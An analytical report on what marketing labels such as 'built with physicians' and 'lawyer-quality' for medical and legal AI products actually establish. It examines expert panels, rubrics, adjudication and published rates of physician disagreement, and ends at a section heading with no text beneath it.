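# What claims of physician-aligned and lawyer-aligned AI warrant when professionals disagree

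## What are companies claiming when they call an AI physician-aligned or lawyer-aligned?

"Physician-aligned" and "lawyer-aligned" are loose labels for several claims that companies often make about the AI systems they sell for medical or legal questions. A company may say that doctors or lawyers helped build the system, that its answers agree with theirs, that it outscores them on a test, or that its work meets their standard. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to behave as people intend, so a physician-aligned system would behave as physicians intend. Neither label specifies which professionals. In practice, they are the members of an expert panel, the doctors or lawyers a vendor uses to write rules, grade outputs or supply answers for the system to match.

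The advertising is usually short. OpenAI describes its health service as "Designed in close collaboration with physicians" in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, titled a press release *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026). In it, the company's chief product officer says Harvey's agents (programs that carry out work in many steps) are "designed by lawyers who've done the work these agents handle". Doctronic, which runs an online AI doctor, offers "clinically-validated AI healthcare that matches physician-level care" in *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* (2025).

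A patient, client or buyer will draw some conclusion from claims like these. But doctors disagree with one another, as do lawyers, often about the same answers that the panel graded. If the experts behind a claim disagreed with one another, or if professionals outside the panel would disagree with them, what a reader may infer depends first on the kind of claim.

### Four kinds of claim

The OpenAI and Harvey sentences are participation claims, or claims that professionals took part in building or testing the system. A list of names, dates and tasks would prove such a claim. But a company could consult two hundred doctors, overrule them all and still truthfully advertise their participation. To infer anything about quality, readers also need to know what the experts asked for and whether the company did it.

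A company makes a concordance claim when it says its system's output matches what professionals decided. Doctronic reports that its AI's treatment plans were consistent with those of human clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits, but the AI's leading diagnosis was the same as the clinician's in only 81% of them. To support such a figure, a company has to say what counts as a match. It also has to show that the professionals decided independently and how often two of them would have matched each other. Even then, the figure measures only agreement, and Doctronic concedes that its study did not establish that either the AI or the doctors were right.

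OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) makes a superiority claim, which is a claim that a system scored higher than professionals on a test. OpenAI asked physicians to answer health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the answers from its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher. In law, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports on CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. Experienced attorneys judged its output stronger than the expert-written answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks, but not on the other thirty or so. A superiority claim needs realistic tasks and graders who do not know who wrote each answer. It also needs a second panel that reaches the same result, because the result depends on the graders' preferences.

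Google DeepMind describes its medical system AMIE as "matching physician performance" in simulated text consultations. Despite the word "matching," this belongs with the superiority claims rather than the concordance claims. It compares how well AMIE and physicians perform, not whether they make the same decisions, and two doctors can earn the same score while giving a patient opposite advice.

The hardest claim to prove is a standard claim, meaning a claim that the system meets the profession's standard. Thomson Reuters calls CoCounsel "Fiduciary-Grade AI". A fiduciary is a person legally obliged to act in someone else's interest. Thomson Reuters' *Legal professional's guide to Fiduciary-Grade AI™* lists four pillars: authoritative legal content, privacy and security, the involvement of subject-matter experts, and outputs that a professional can verify. These are sensible requirements for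 a legal tool, but Thomson Reuters wrote the standard itself, and the pillars include no limit on how often the tool may be wrong. The company's product page, *CoCounsel*, also states that professionals remain responsible for the work they sign off on, so the duty of care implied by the name stays with the lawyer.

To prove a claim that its AI meets a standard, a company would have to name an external standard, with its date and jurisdiction, and show that the system meets it in the kind of case at hand. Thomson Reuters applies a similar test to other vendors, telling buyers to treat broad claims of compliance with attorney ethics rules as a red flag unless the vendor gives specifics. OpenAI says it evaluates its health model "against clinical standards," but it uses its own standard, HealthBench, a set of test conversations and grading criteria that it created with input from its own physicians.

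### From the panel to the slogan

The vendor first recruits experts, and its choice of experts determines which part of the profession the system will follow. The experts then put their judgment into a form engineers can use. They may write rules, or they may compare answers without knowing where each came from. SiliconANGLE reports that subject-matter experts made such blind comparisons for a model Thomson Reuters trained. Two other forms, the reference answer and the rubric, matter more for published scores.

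A reference answer is an expert's answer that testers treat as correct when they judge the AI's. *Legal AI Benchmarking* (Thomson Reuters, 2024) describes how an attorney does the task by hand, colleagues review the result, and a tester compares CoCounsel's output with it point by point. In one example, the question was whether a customer could, without the supplier's prior consent, transfer a contract to a company that acquires the customer in a merger. The reference answer was yes, with 30 days' prior written notice. CoCounsel's short answer was "Yes, with notice", and the 30 days appeared only in the longer explanation. Thomson Reuters accepted this as a minor difference. Another lawyer could reasonably have failed it, because a client who reads only the short answer wouldn't learn how much notice to give. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes the method as defining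 what correct, complete legal work looks like, which is a strong claim for answers drafted and reviewed by one company's attorneys.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, for grading an answer. An invented medical criterion might give 5 points to an answer that tells a patient with two days of back pain that it is safe to wait two weeks before seeing a doctor. An invented legal criterion might give 4 points to an answer that advises the client to refuse the unlimited indemnity, a promise to cover all of the other side's losses. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which an AI has to find the clauses in a company's contracts that a fictional takeover of the company would trigger. The task's rubric has 57 pass-or-fail criteria on nine legal issues. For health, OpenAI says in *Launching Health in ChatGPT*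 (2026) that physicians help develop rubrics "that define what a strong response should do".

Adjudication is the step that turns experts' conflicting verdicts into one official verdict. A vendor can take a majority vote, let a senior colleague decide, or have the experts talk until they agree, or it can discard the question instead. Thomson Reuters sends doubtful reference answers to a second attorney and may drop a test when its attorneys do not agree enough. It acknowledges that their opinions of the correct answer "can reasonably vary".

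Experts cannot read every answer a system produces, so vendors commonly have a language model grade the answers against a rubric or reference answer. "Aligned" can also describe this grader. *PLawBench* (2026), a legal test with about 12,500 rubric items, uses a grader "aligned with human expert judgments". A hurried reader could take the phrase as praise for the ten models tested, but none of them performed strongly.

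Developers can also use rubric scores to train the system. The system writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Grupen and colleagues offer their criteria for both grading and training. OpenAI (2026), announcing its products for hospitals, said that physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". This is a reasonable way to improve a system, but when the same panel or a similar one also supplies the test, a high score may show mainly that the system has learned what that panel likes.

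Under the method in Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), a grader adds up the points an answer earns, subtracts penalties for faults such as invented facts, and divides by the positive points available. If the indemnity criterion is worth four points in a ten-point rubric, a memo that meets every other criterion but advises the client to accept the clause scores 6 out of 10. If the panel had removed the criterion as a matter of taste, the same memo would have scored 6 out of 6.

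Harvey presented its models' average rubric score as a share of a lawyer's work, saying they produced "74% of a final, expert lawyer-quality work product". But the missing quarter might be the part that makes a memo safe to send. General-purpose models have since reached 90% on the same test, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). Harvey's newer benchmark drops partial credit and counts a task as done only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue for this standard on the grounds that a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal is incomplete.

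*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run of that benchmark by the independent testing company Vals AI, shows how much the counting rule matters. In November 2026 the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria each, so a model that misses fewer than 4% of them still misses about two per task. A company could advertise either the 96.3% or the 27.1%. The strict rule, which counts a task only if every criterion is met, has a weakness where experts disagree, because a single contested criterion, one that a substantial share of qualified lawyers would reject or apply differently, can fail an otherwise complete piece of work. OpenAI cautioned readers not to interpret one set of HealthBench scores as percentage accuracy, but slogans seldom include such cautions.

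### What a split verdict can mean

Suppose two doctors grade the same AI answer on the back-pain criterion and disagree about whether it was met. One of them may have made a mistake, such as skipping the sentence that contained the advice. Or the patient may not have mentioned their age or a history of cancer, and each doctor made a different assumption. Or both doctors may have read everything and know the same research, but disagree about how much risk is acceptable to spare someone an unnecessary appointment. Two lawyers can disagree about the indemnity criterion for the same reasons. One may have overlooked a cap on liability in an annex, nobody may have told them whether the client had insurance, or one may be willing to give up the point to close the deal while the other is not.

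When professionals disagree because of an error or missing facts, the vendor can correct the error or supply the facts. When competent experts hold different views, there is nothing to correct, and a majority vote records only which view had more supporters on that panel. The rubric can also contain errors. Vals AI notes that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private test set.

It is hard to establish how much each source of disagreement contributes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the verdicts of 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the cases they graded. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of a split, while ambiguity in the medicine itself made no detectable difference. This suggests that vendors could prevent some disagreement by writing fuller test cases, but it does not show that competent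 doctors rarely hold different views. Doctors can agree that an AI handled an unsettled medical question well, and they can disagree about its tone or caution even when the medicine is settled. HealthBench's creators list risk tolerance and communication style among the causes of disagreement. The labels for missing information and ambiguity together explained only about 3% of the variation, and because no physician graded the same case twice, there is no way to tell from the data whether a verdict reflected a lapse of attention or a considered opinion.

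Borgohain and Mariathas point out that once testers reduce several verdicts to one correct answer, nobody reading the score can tell whether the model got the case wrong or agreed with the minority of physicians.

### Claims with an agreed answer and claims without one

Some claims largely avoid this problem. Anyone with access to a legal database can settle whether a court case cited in a memo exists, and a panel of eminent lawyers would add nothing to the finding. Alexander points out that a fabricated case is serious but fairly easy to catch once someone tries to verify it. A real case that does not support the statement attached to it is harder to catch, because someone has to read the passage and decide what it supports. Judging whether the whole memo is good is harder still, because that depends on which issues deserve space, how firmly to advise, and what the client can tolerate. Even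 a summary has no single right form, as Ashraf (2025) acknowledges for Thomson Reuters in *The brains behind the bot*, because some users want detail and others want brevity.

Both kinds of question can go into the same rubric. In its simplest form, a rubric score is a sum, w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ, where each c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a task with one checkable answer as the special case in which k = 1, the weight is 1, and the only criterion is a match with the known answer. Developers use the general form to train systems on tasks with no such answer, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this practice. The sum counts a point for "the cited case exists" the same way as a point for "the memo advises refusing the indemnity", and the published percentage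 does not show how many of each it contains. A reader can check whether the case exists without relying on the panel, but the panel's opinion is the only evidence that the memo should advise refusing the indemnity. How far a reader can trust that part of the claim therefore depends on what they can find out about who the experts were and how many of their peers would have agreed.

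## What do the labels "clinician-validated" and "built with lawyers" reveal about the experts?

Vendors of medical AI usually publish how many experts took part and sometimes where they have practised. Legal vendors rarely give a number, though two name some of the people involved. None of the eight labels compared here comes with a figure for how often the experts agreed with one another.

OpenAI presents the experts behind ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, under the heading "Built with physicians". It says it worked over two years with more than 260 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and that they gave feedback on outputs more than 600,000 times. For ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for US doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, OpenAI advertises a result instead. It says in the launch announcement, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI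 launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, that physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations in their daily work and that physicians rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate. OpenAI gives none of these figures on the product's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, where it tells clinicians to verify information independently as appropriate.

*Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) credits Microsoft's own clinical team and a similar external panel of over 230 physicians from more than 24 countries. Hippocratic AI sells voice agents that phone patients about medication, appointments and recovery. Its home page, *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, claims that it is the only company "Clinically Validated on Outputs", citing over 7,700 US clinicians and 775,000 test calls. The word "only" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test, in which physicians also rated outputs.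 *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) lists 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians in an earlier, smaller version of Hippocratic AI's panel. In the company's announcement of that round, its chief executive spoke of "hiring" the clinicians, which implies that the company paid them.

In law, Harvey says its in-house legal research team designed BigLaw Bench, the test behind its "lawyer-quality" score. The team consists of attorneys who have worked at large commercial firms. Harvey's newer benchmark has over 75,000 "expert-written" criteria, according to Grupen and colleagues. Thomson Reuters advertises tasks "authored by practitioners", and Alexander credits one to Jon Faria, an editor at the company's Practical Law service and a former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis. LexisNexis describes its assistant, *Lexis+ with Protégé*, as "Built by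 legal and AI experts".

In the table, "not stated" means only that the vendor did not give the information alongside the label. It may have published it elsewhere.

| Product and label | Number of experts | Credentials | How chosen | Pay or employment | Country or jurisdiction | What they did | Agreement reported? | Dissent reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, OpenAI: "Built with physicians" | More than 260 | Physicians in dozens of specialties | Not stated | Not stated | Have practised in 60 countries | Gave feedback on outputs over 600,000 times | Not stated | Not stated |
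| ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI quoted by TechTarget: 99.6% "safe and accurate" | Not stated | Physicians | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Tested 6,924 conversations and rated responses | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copilot Health, Gross and colleagues: "informed by an external panel" | Over 230, plus an internal team | Physicians | Not stated | Internal team works for Microsoft; external panel not stated | More than 24 countries | Gave expertise and safety feedback | Not stated | Not stated |
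| Polaris voice agents, Hippocratic AI: "Clinically Validated on Outputs" | Over 7,700 | Licensed clinicians, mostly nurses in the 2025 study | Not stated | Hired by the vendor | United States | Made test calls and scored responses | Minimum level set for one benchmark, value not given | Not stated |
| BigLaw Bench, Harvey: "lawyer-quality" | Not stated | Attorneys with large-firm experience | Not stated | In-house team | Not stated | Designed tasks and rubrics | Not stated | Not stated |
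| Legal Agent Benchmark, Grupen and colleagues: "expert-written" | Not stated | Not stated beyond "expert" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Wrote over 75,000 criteria | Not stated | Not stated |
| CoCounsel, Alexander: "authored by practitioners" | One author named; number of reviewers not stated | Former law-firm partner; "experienced attorneys" | Not stated | Author is an employee; reviewers not stated | Not stated | Wrote tasks; reviewed output on 50 tasks | Not stated | Not stated |
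| Lexis+ with Protégé, LexisNexis: "Built by legal and AI experts" | Over 2,000, including technologists and data scientists | "Subject matter experts" | Not stated | Employees | Not stated | Develop, fine-tune and validate the AI | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI has published more about disagreement among physicians than its product pages show. It released the individual verdicts physicians gave in HealthBench, its health test, so outside researchers could count how often the physicians disagreed. But to learn this, a patient who reads "Built with physicians" would have to know that the dataset exists and be able to analyse it.

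### Hundreds of doctors, two opinions

A large panel can supply very few opinions on any one question. HealthBench involved 262 physicians, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the verdicts of 186 of them. Those 186 made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases, where a case is one AI response checked against one criterion. The median number of judgments per case was two and the maximum was five, so more than 250 of the 262 physicians gave no verdict on any given case.

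Agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence of a wider consensus. Suppose three in ten doctors would reject an answer as unsafe. Two doctors picked at random would still both accept it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With five doctors, the chance of unanimous approval falls to about 17%. Adding physicians to a company's pool doesn't change these odds unless more of them review the same answer.

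An OpenAI spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's, for its article *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, that many of the physicians who helped with ChatGPT Health also took part in HealthBench. OpenAI has not said whether the 600,000 items of feedback were spread as thinly as the HealthBench verdicts. They average about 2,300 per physician, which is a lot of work, but the total does not measure how much the physicians agreed.

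It is unclear whether OpenAI is counting pieces of feedback or the outputs reviewed. On 7 January 2026 it said the physicians had "provided feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times". A day later, when announcing its products for hospitals, it said the group had reviewed more than 600,000 outputs. If three doctors comment on one answer, that is three pieces of feedback but only one output reviewed. The difference matters because agreement can't be measured unless at least two doctors judge the same answer. By June the total had passed 700,000 responses, and OpenAI added that a physician reviews a new one every few minutes, which also measures volume.

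The country counts have a similar weakness. OpenAI's panel of about 260 physicians covers 60 countries and 26 specialties, or 1,560 possible combinations. If each physician counts for one country and one specialty, about five in six combinations have no physician. A physician who "practised in" a country may also have left it years ago. Someone in Ohio with a heart condition would learn more from the number of American cardiologists on the panel than from the number of countries. Gross and colleagues omit the same detail for Copilot Health. Microsoft launched it only in the United States but described its panel by the number of countries the members came from.

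LexisNexis counts "technologists, data scientists, and subject matter experts" together, so its total of 2,000 people could include 1,500 lawyers or 50. According to a LexisNexis press release, the company's legal subject matter experts rated hundreds of thousands of sample answers for use in tuning the model, but the release doesn't give the number of experts who did the rating.

Hippocratic AI's 775,000 calls appear to be a running total across versions of its system. Bhimani reported 307,038 calls up to Polaris 3.0, and Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* gave more than 725,000 when the company was promoting Polaris 5.0. The company has added only around 50,000 calls since then, so most of the calls tested models that it has replaced. The home page does not give the number of calls used to calculate Polaris 6.0's score of 99.90% correct advice.

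A large panel also doesn't guarantee that a system will satisfy other doctors. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the medical emergencies in an independent test, though OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use the product.

### The other 0.4 percent

The figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians seems more informative than a headcount because it reports a result, but it doesn't establish how many responses failed. OpenAI's percentage leaves 0.4% of responses that physicians did not rate as both safe and accurate. If physicians rated one response in each of the 6,924 conversations, that is about 28 failures, or between 25 and 31 allowing for rounding. If they rated three per conversation, it is about 83.

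OpenAI's announcement combines safety and accuracy in a single percentage, so readers can't tell what was wrong with those 28 answers. If each had only an outdated citation, that would be a good result for a tool that doctors are supposed to check, but it would not be if each recommended a dangerous dose. Hippocratic AI gives more detail. Its clinicians sort each response into one of five grades: correct, wrong but harmless, minor harm, severe harm or fatal.

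It is also unclear who rated each response. The physician who asked the question may have rated the answer alone, in which case no disagreement could appear in the data. If several physicians rated each response, OpenAI must have had a rule for combining their verdicts. If that rule failed a response only when two doctors objected, the 0.4% would leave out every response that only one of them considered unsafe. The figure also depends on how the raters checked accuracy, because doctors often consult a reference tool when they do not know the answer, and they can then miss a plausible mistake.

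"Safe" could mean that a patient who followed the advice exactly would come to no harm, or that a competent clinician would notice any problem before acting on it. The second meaning is easier to satisfy and fits OpenAI's instruction that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions. Under either meaning, doctors could disagree about an answer that contains nothing false but leaves out a warning sign.

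The mix of tasks also affects the percentage. The advisers used the tool for clinical care, documentation and research, and a badly phrased referral letter is less likely to hurt someone than bad treatment advice. If a third of the conversations concerned clinical care and all 28 failures occurred there, the failure rate for clinical care would be 1.2%, three times the overall rate. OpenAI may have a breakdown that rules this out, but the announcement does not include one.

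In a smaller part of the same announcement, OpenAI does give the number of experts per case. For 355 examples, three independent physicians each listed the sources an answer should cite, and OpenAI says ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than human physicians did. OpenAI doesn't report how often the three physicians chose the same sources. If they rarely did, the system had no single correct list to match.

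The same product scored only 59.0 overall on HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI released alongside it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This does not contradict the 99.6%, because physicians trying to expose weaknesses supplied about a third of the test's examples, OpenAI deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, and a safe answer can lose points for being incomplete. Both figures rest on physicians' judgments of the same product, and a company could truthfully advertise either.

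OpenAI's choice to test in doctors' daily work deserves some credit. Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of language models in healthcare published between 2022 and 2024. Only 5% used real patient data, and almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, according to OpenEvidence's *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*. The review covers research studies, not product labels, and the studies predate ChatGPT Health, ChatGPT for Clinicians and Copilot Health. But it shows that evaluations of medical AI often had little to do with patients, so a buyer who sees "validated" should ask what the experts examined.

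### How vendors choose and employ their experts

Only the table's column on dissent is emptier than its column on selection. Selection matters because a vendor can get agreement by choosing experts who are likely to agree. It might recruit from hospitals that already buy its product, or drop graders as careless because their verdicts differ from everyone else's. Some of those graders will be careless, but others may hold a minority view that many doctors outside the panel share. Removing them raises the agreement rate even though no one's opinion has changed.

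The phrase "clinically validated" can also lead a reader to picture a panel of doctors when most of the validators were nurses, who made up 96% of the clinicians in the study that Bhimani describes. Nurses were arguably the right choice for that product, since the agent did not diagnose and spent its calls on patient education, follow-up and administration.

In law, the people who write the test often work for the company that sells the product. Employees have time to build realistic tasks and can correct them later, but the vendor then judges its system by its own idea of good work. Harvey says it evaluates work done by lawyers "reflective of our client base", which means large firms. A tenant's lawyer or a sole practitioner might want a shorter memo with fewer caveats. None of the legal vendors in the table states which country's lawyers took part, which matters because a lawyer trained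 in New York may not be qualified to judge a contract governed by German law.

Thomson Reuters gives readers more to check by naming Faria. His task requires the system to assess an antitrust complaint and write a memo for the client, which fits his career. Alexander says he drew on a problem from his practice and applied the expectations he would have of a junior lawyer. The attorneys who reviewed CoCounsel's work on the 50 tasks are anonymous, so a buyer can't tell whether they were outsiders or colleagues of the people who wrote the reference answers.

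Harvey credits 18 people for BigLaw Bench without saying which are lawyers. Its newer benchmark has an average of about 3,100 "expert-written" criteria in each of 24 practice areas, but the label does not show how many experts wrote the criteria for each area. Grupen and colleagues say the tasks began with real matters that practising lawyers had handled, and that a system for generating documents and scenarios then helped produce tasks at scale. Harvey partly makes up for the missing names by publishing the benchmark and inviting lawyers to audit the rubrics. An antitrust lawyer can object to a criterion without knowing who wrote it, although the objection will not show how many of the original experts shared it.

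Hippocratic AI's *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* gives the fullest account of a procedure for handling disagreement. To test whether its agents recognise when a patient needs a human, the company had three registered nurses label each of 3,400 call transcripts. It measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance. A senior clinician decided the label for cases that fell below a preset threshold. The company does not report the threshold or how many cases the senior clinician decided. Kappa describes agreement over a set of cases, and the company does not explain how it used the statistic to accept or reject a single transcript.

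Those omissions affect the result. Hippocratic AI reports that Polaris 5.0 made the correct decision 99.75% of the time, with a margin of error from 99.54% to 99.87%. That means it was wrong on eight or nine of the 3,400 transcripts. The margin accounts for chance in which transcripts ended up in the test, but not for the possibility that a different senior clinician would have labelled some of them differently. If about a dozen labels changed, that uncertainty would exceed the one Hippocratic AI reports.

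In the larger programme of test calls, according to Bhimani, internal nurses reviewed the calls that a clinician had flagged for a possible error, and a physician adjudicated where necessary. If unflagged calls received no second review, this process could remove false alarms but could not catch errors the first clinician had missed, so the resulting error rate would tend to be too low.

### The case for an imperfect panel

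Vendors can fairly reply that a real panel is better than none. Bhimani reports that the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% before the first Polaris model to 99.38% with Polaris 3.0, as clinicians found errors and engineers corrected them. These are the company's own figures, from the same programme that guided the corrections. Still, a panel can find faults without representing the profession. If one nurse notices that an agent has confused hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, the company should fix it whether or not anyone else noticed. But one nurse's approval of an answer is little evidence that other nurses would approve of it.

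Vendors can also limit their reliance on opinion. Hippocratic AI takes its answers on drug interactions and laboratory values from official drug labels, a public drug database and published guidelines, so a buyer can check those answers without knowing anything about the panel. In law, Alexander similarly argues that a task reconstructed from practice is a better test than an invented scenario judged against another AI model's answer. That seems right, even if other antitrust lawyers would have written Faria's reference answer differently.

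Naming experts can cause problems for them, their employers and their clients. A doctor named beside a product may receive complaints from patients it has harmed, and a hospital may not want readers to take one employee's side work as its endorsement. If test tasks come from real legal matters, a lawyer's name and practice area could help a competitor guess the client. Even so, the HealthBench report identified its physicians, and Becker's was able to list several with their hospitals, including UPMC in Pittsburgh and Mass General Brigham.

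But privacy cannot explain most of the gaps in the table. OpenAI could publish how many physicians rated each response, how it recruited them, whether it paid them and how often they agreed, without identifying anyone. Very small panels are a partial exception, because if three attorneys in one office review a memo and the company reports that one dissented, their colleagues may well guess who it was. Thomson Reuters might reasonably keep individual votes private for that reason, but it could still disclose how many attorneys reviewed each task.

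## How often do doctors disagree about the same AI answer?

In HealthBench, physicians who checked the same AI answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This figure comes from Borgohain and Mariathas and covers the original test, not the newer HealthBench Professional. Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of the cases, so a split was usually one against one.

Those physicians were also applying criteria that their colleagues had already approved. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, but the released verdicts cover only 34 of them. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) describes these as high-impact criteria that had passed multiple rounds of validation. The physicians mostly disagreed about whether an answer met the criteria rather than whether the criteria were right, so the 22.5% is a poor guide to how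 many doctors would reject a vendor's criteria outright.

### Harsh graders explain very little

A few unusually strict or lenient doctors explain little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas divided up the variance in the verdicts, a measure of how much they differ from one another. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

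The 81.8% remainder includes more than disagreement between doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute it to noise in the physicians' judgment, but their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also contains differences between good and bad answers that both doctors recognised. The split rate allows a rough correction. Disagreement within a case contributes half the split rate, or about 0.113, and the total variance of a verdict that is favourable 77% of the time is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. By that estimate, doctors disagreeing about the same case still account for most of the variance, roughly 64%.

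Medical specialty made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. They split on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases, and no two of the 26 specialties differed reliably once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The type of task mattered somewhat more. The split rate was 30.0% for criteria about seeking more context and 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty.

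The physicians split most over borderline answers and least over clearly good or clearly bad ones. They split in 38.5% of cases where fewer than half of the verdicts on an answer were favourable, compared with 1.9% where more than 94% were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same verdicts determine both the answer's quality score and whether its graders split. When Borgohain and Mariathas scored quality without the verdict in question, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation. A company can still probably raise its agreement rate by giving the panel routine questions that its system answers well. Picking out the contested answers in advance would be harder, since the researchers did only slightly better than guessing when they tried to predict splits from the wording and length of the material.

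### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 8,526 cases with these labels. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where only the medicine was unsettled. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded.

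The paper reports these differences as odds ratios. The odds of a split are the share of cases that split divided by the share that did not. These odds were 0.280 / 0.720 = 0.389 for questions with missing or ambiguous information and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.152 for questions with no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives the reported ratio of 2.55, allowing for rounding. The ratio for unsettled medicine was 1.01, where 1 means no difference.

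If fuller test questions brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, only about three in ten of the splits in the labelled cases would disappear. In another comparison, physicians split on 35.3% of cases whose questions lacked enough context, and still on 25.8% of those with enough.

The doctors were judging the AI's answer, so the ratio of 1.01 does not mean that they agree about contested medicine. Suppose a patient asks about a treatment with conflicting evidence, and a criterion requires the answer to acknowledge the conflict. Two doctors who would prescribe different treatments could both mark the criterion as met. Their disagreement would show up only if the criterion required one of the treatments, and such a criterion might never have passed validation.

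The labelling could hide disagreement too. Physicians had to reach a consensus that the medicine was unsettled before a question received that label, so a question may have gone without it if one doctor considered the medicine settled and another did not, perhaps because they followed contradictory guidelines. Given the estimate's margin of error, the true odds of a split on unsettled questions could be anywhere from 18% lower to 25% higher than on questions with no uncertainty.

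Psychiatrists have disagreed far more, and their disagreements look like real differences of professional opinion. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when the scores have almost nothing in common. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities scored, well below the 0.40 the researchers describe as the usual minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm.

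In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their scores, but the reasons reflected different approaches to care: putting safety first, prioritising engagement with the person, or emphasising cultural context. Some psychiatrists also scored consistently higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Differences in leniency mattered little in HealthBench, perhaps because its physicians could only mark a narrow criterion as met or not met.

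Three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, and they were judging single replies with no patient history, which may partly explain why they disagreed. A psychiatrist who doesn't know whether someone has attempted suicide before has to rely on a general view of risk, and these three held different views. If that is what happened, including patient history in the test would have removed some of the disagreement, even though their underlying differences were real.

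Averaging a panel's scores can also make its members look more consistent than they are. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five clinicians rated 90 AI answers to medical cases, and the reliability of their averaged scores was 0.49. The standard formula for estimating one member's reliability from the panel's gives 0.49 / (5 − 4 × 0.49), or about 0.16, so a company that used one clinician per answer could not rely on the panel's figure.

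### Agreement beyond chance

The HealthBench physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, which sounds respectable. But most of their verdicts were favourable, so they would often have agreed even if they had graded at random. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their verdicts. Two doctors choosing "met" at random at that rate would both choose it in 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.593 of cases and both choose "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.053. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.646, and kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. The doctors achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. This figure is approximate because some cases had more than two graders, and one dissenter among five counts as a split.

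For 400 cases with two doctors each, the same rates would give these results:

| | Second doctor: met | Second doctor: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: met | 263 | 45 |
| First doctor: not met | 45 | 47 |

The doctors agree on favourable verdicts much more reliably than on unfavourable ones. The first doctor marks 92 answers as "not met", and the second agrees on only 47 of them. So when one doctor says an answer failed to give an emergency warning, a second doctor agrees only about half the time.

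Kappa depends on the share of favourable verdicts as well as on how often the doctors agree. If half of the verdicts had been favourable, the same 77.5% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55. A company that reports kappa should therefore also report the share of favourable verdicts.

Doctors agree more when they mark short factual answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark AI answers to 200 questions taken from medical students' flashcards. The physicians could see the flashcard's answer. On average, two of them agreed on 84.1% of the AI answers and disagreed on about one in six, with a kappa of 0.612. Raw agreement was highest, at 89.1%, for a small model that was right only about one time in seven. Much of that agreement was due to chance, because most of the model's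 answers were wrong.

### Two groups of doctors in China

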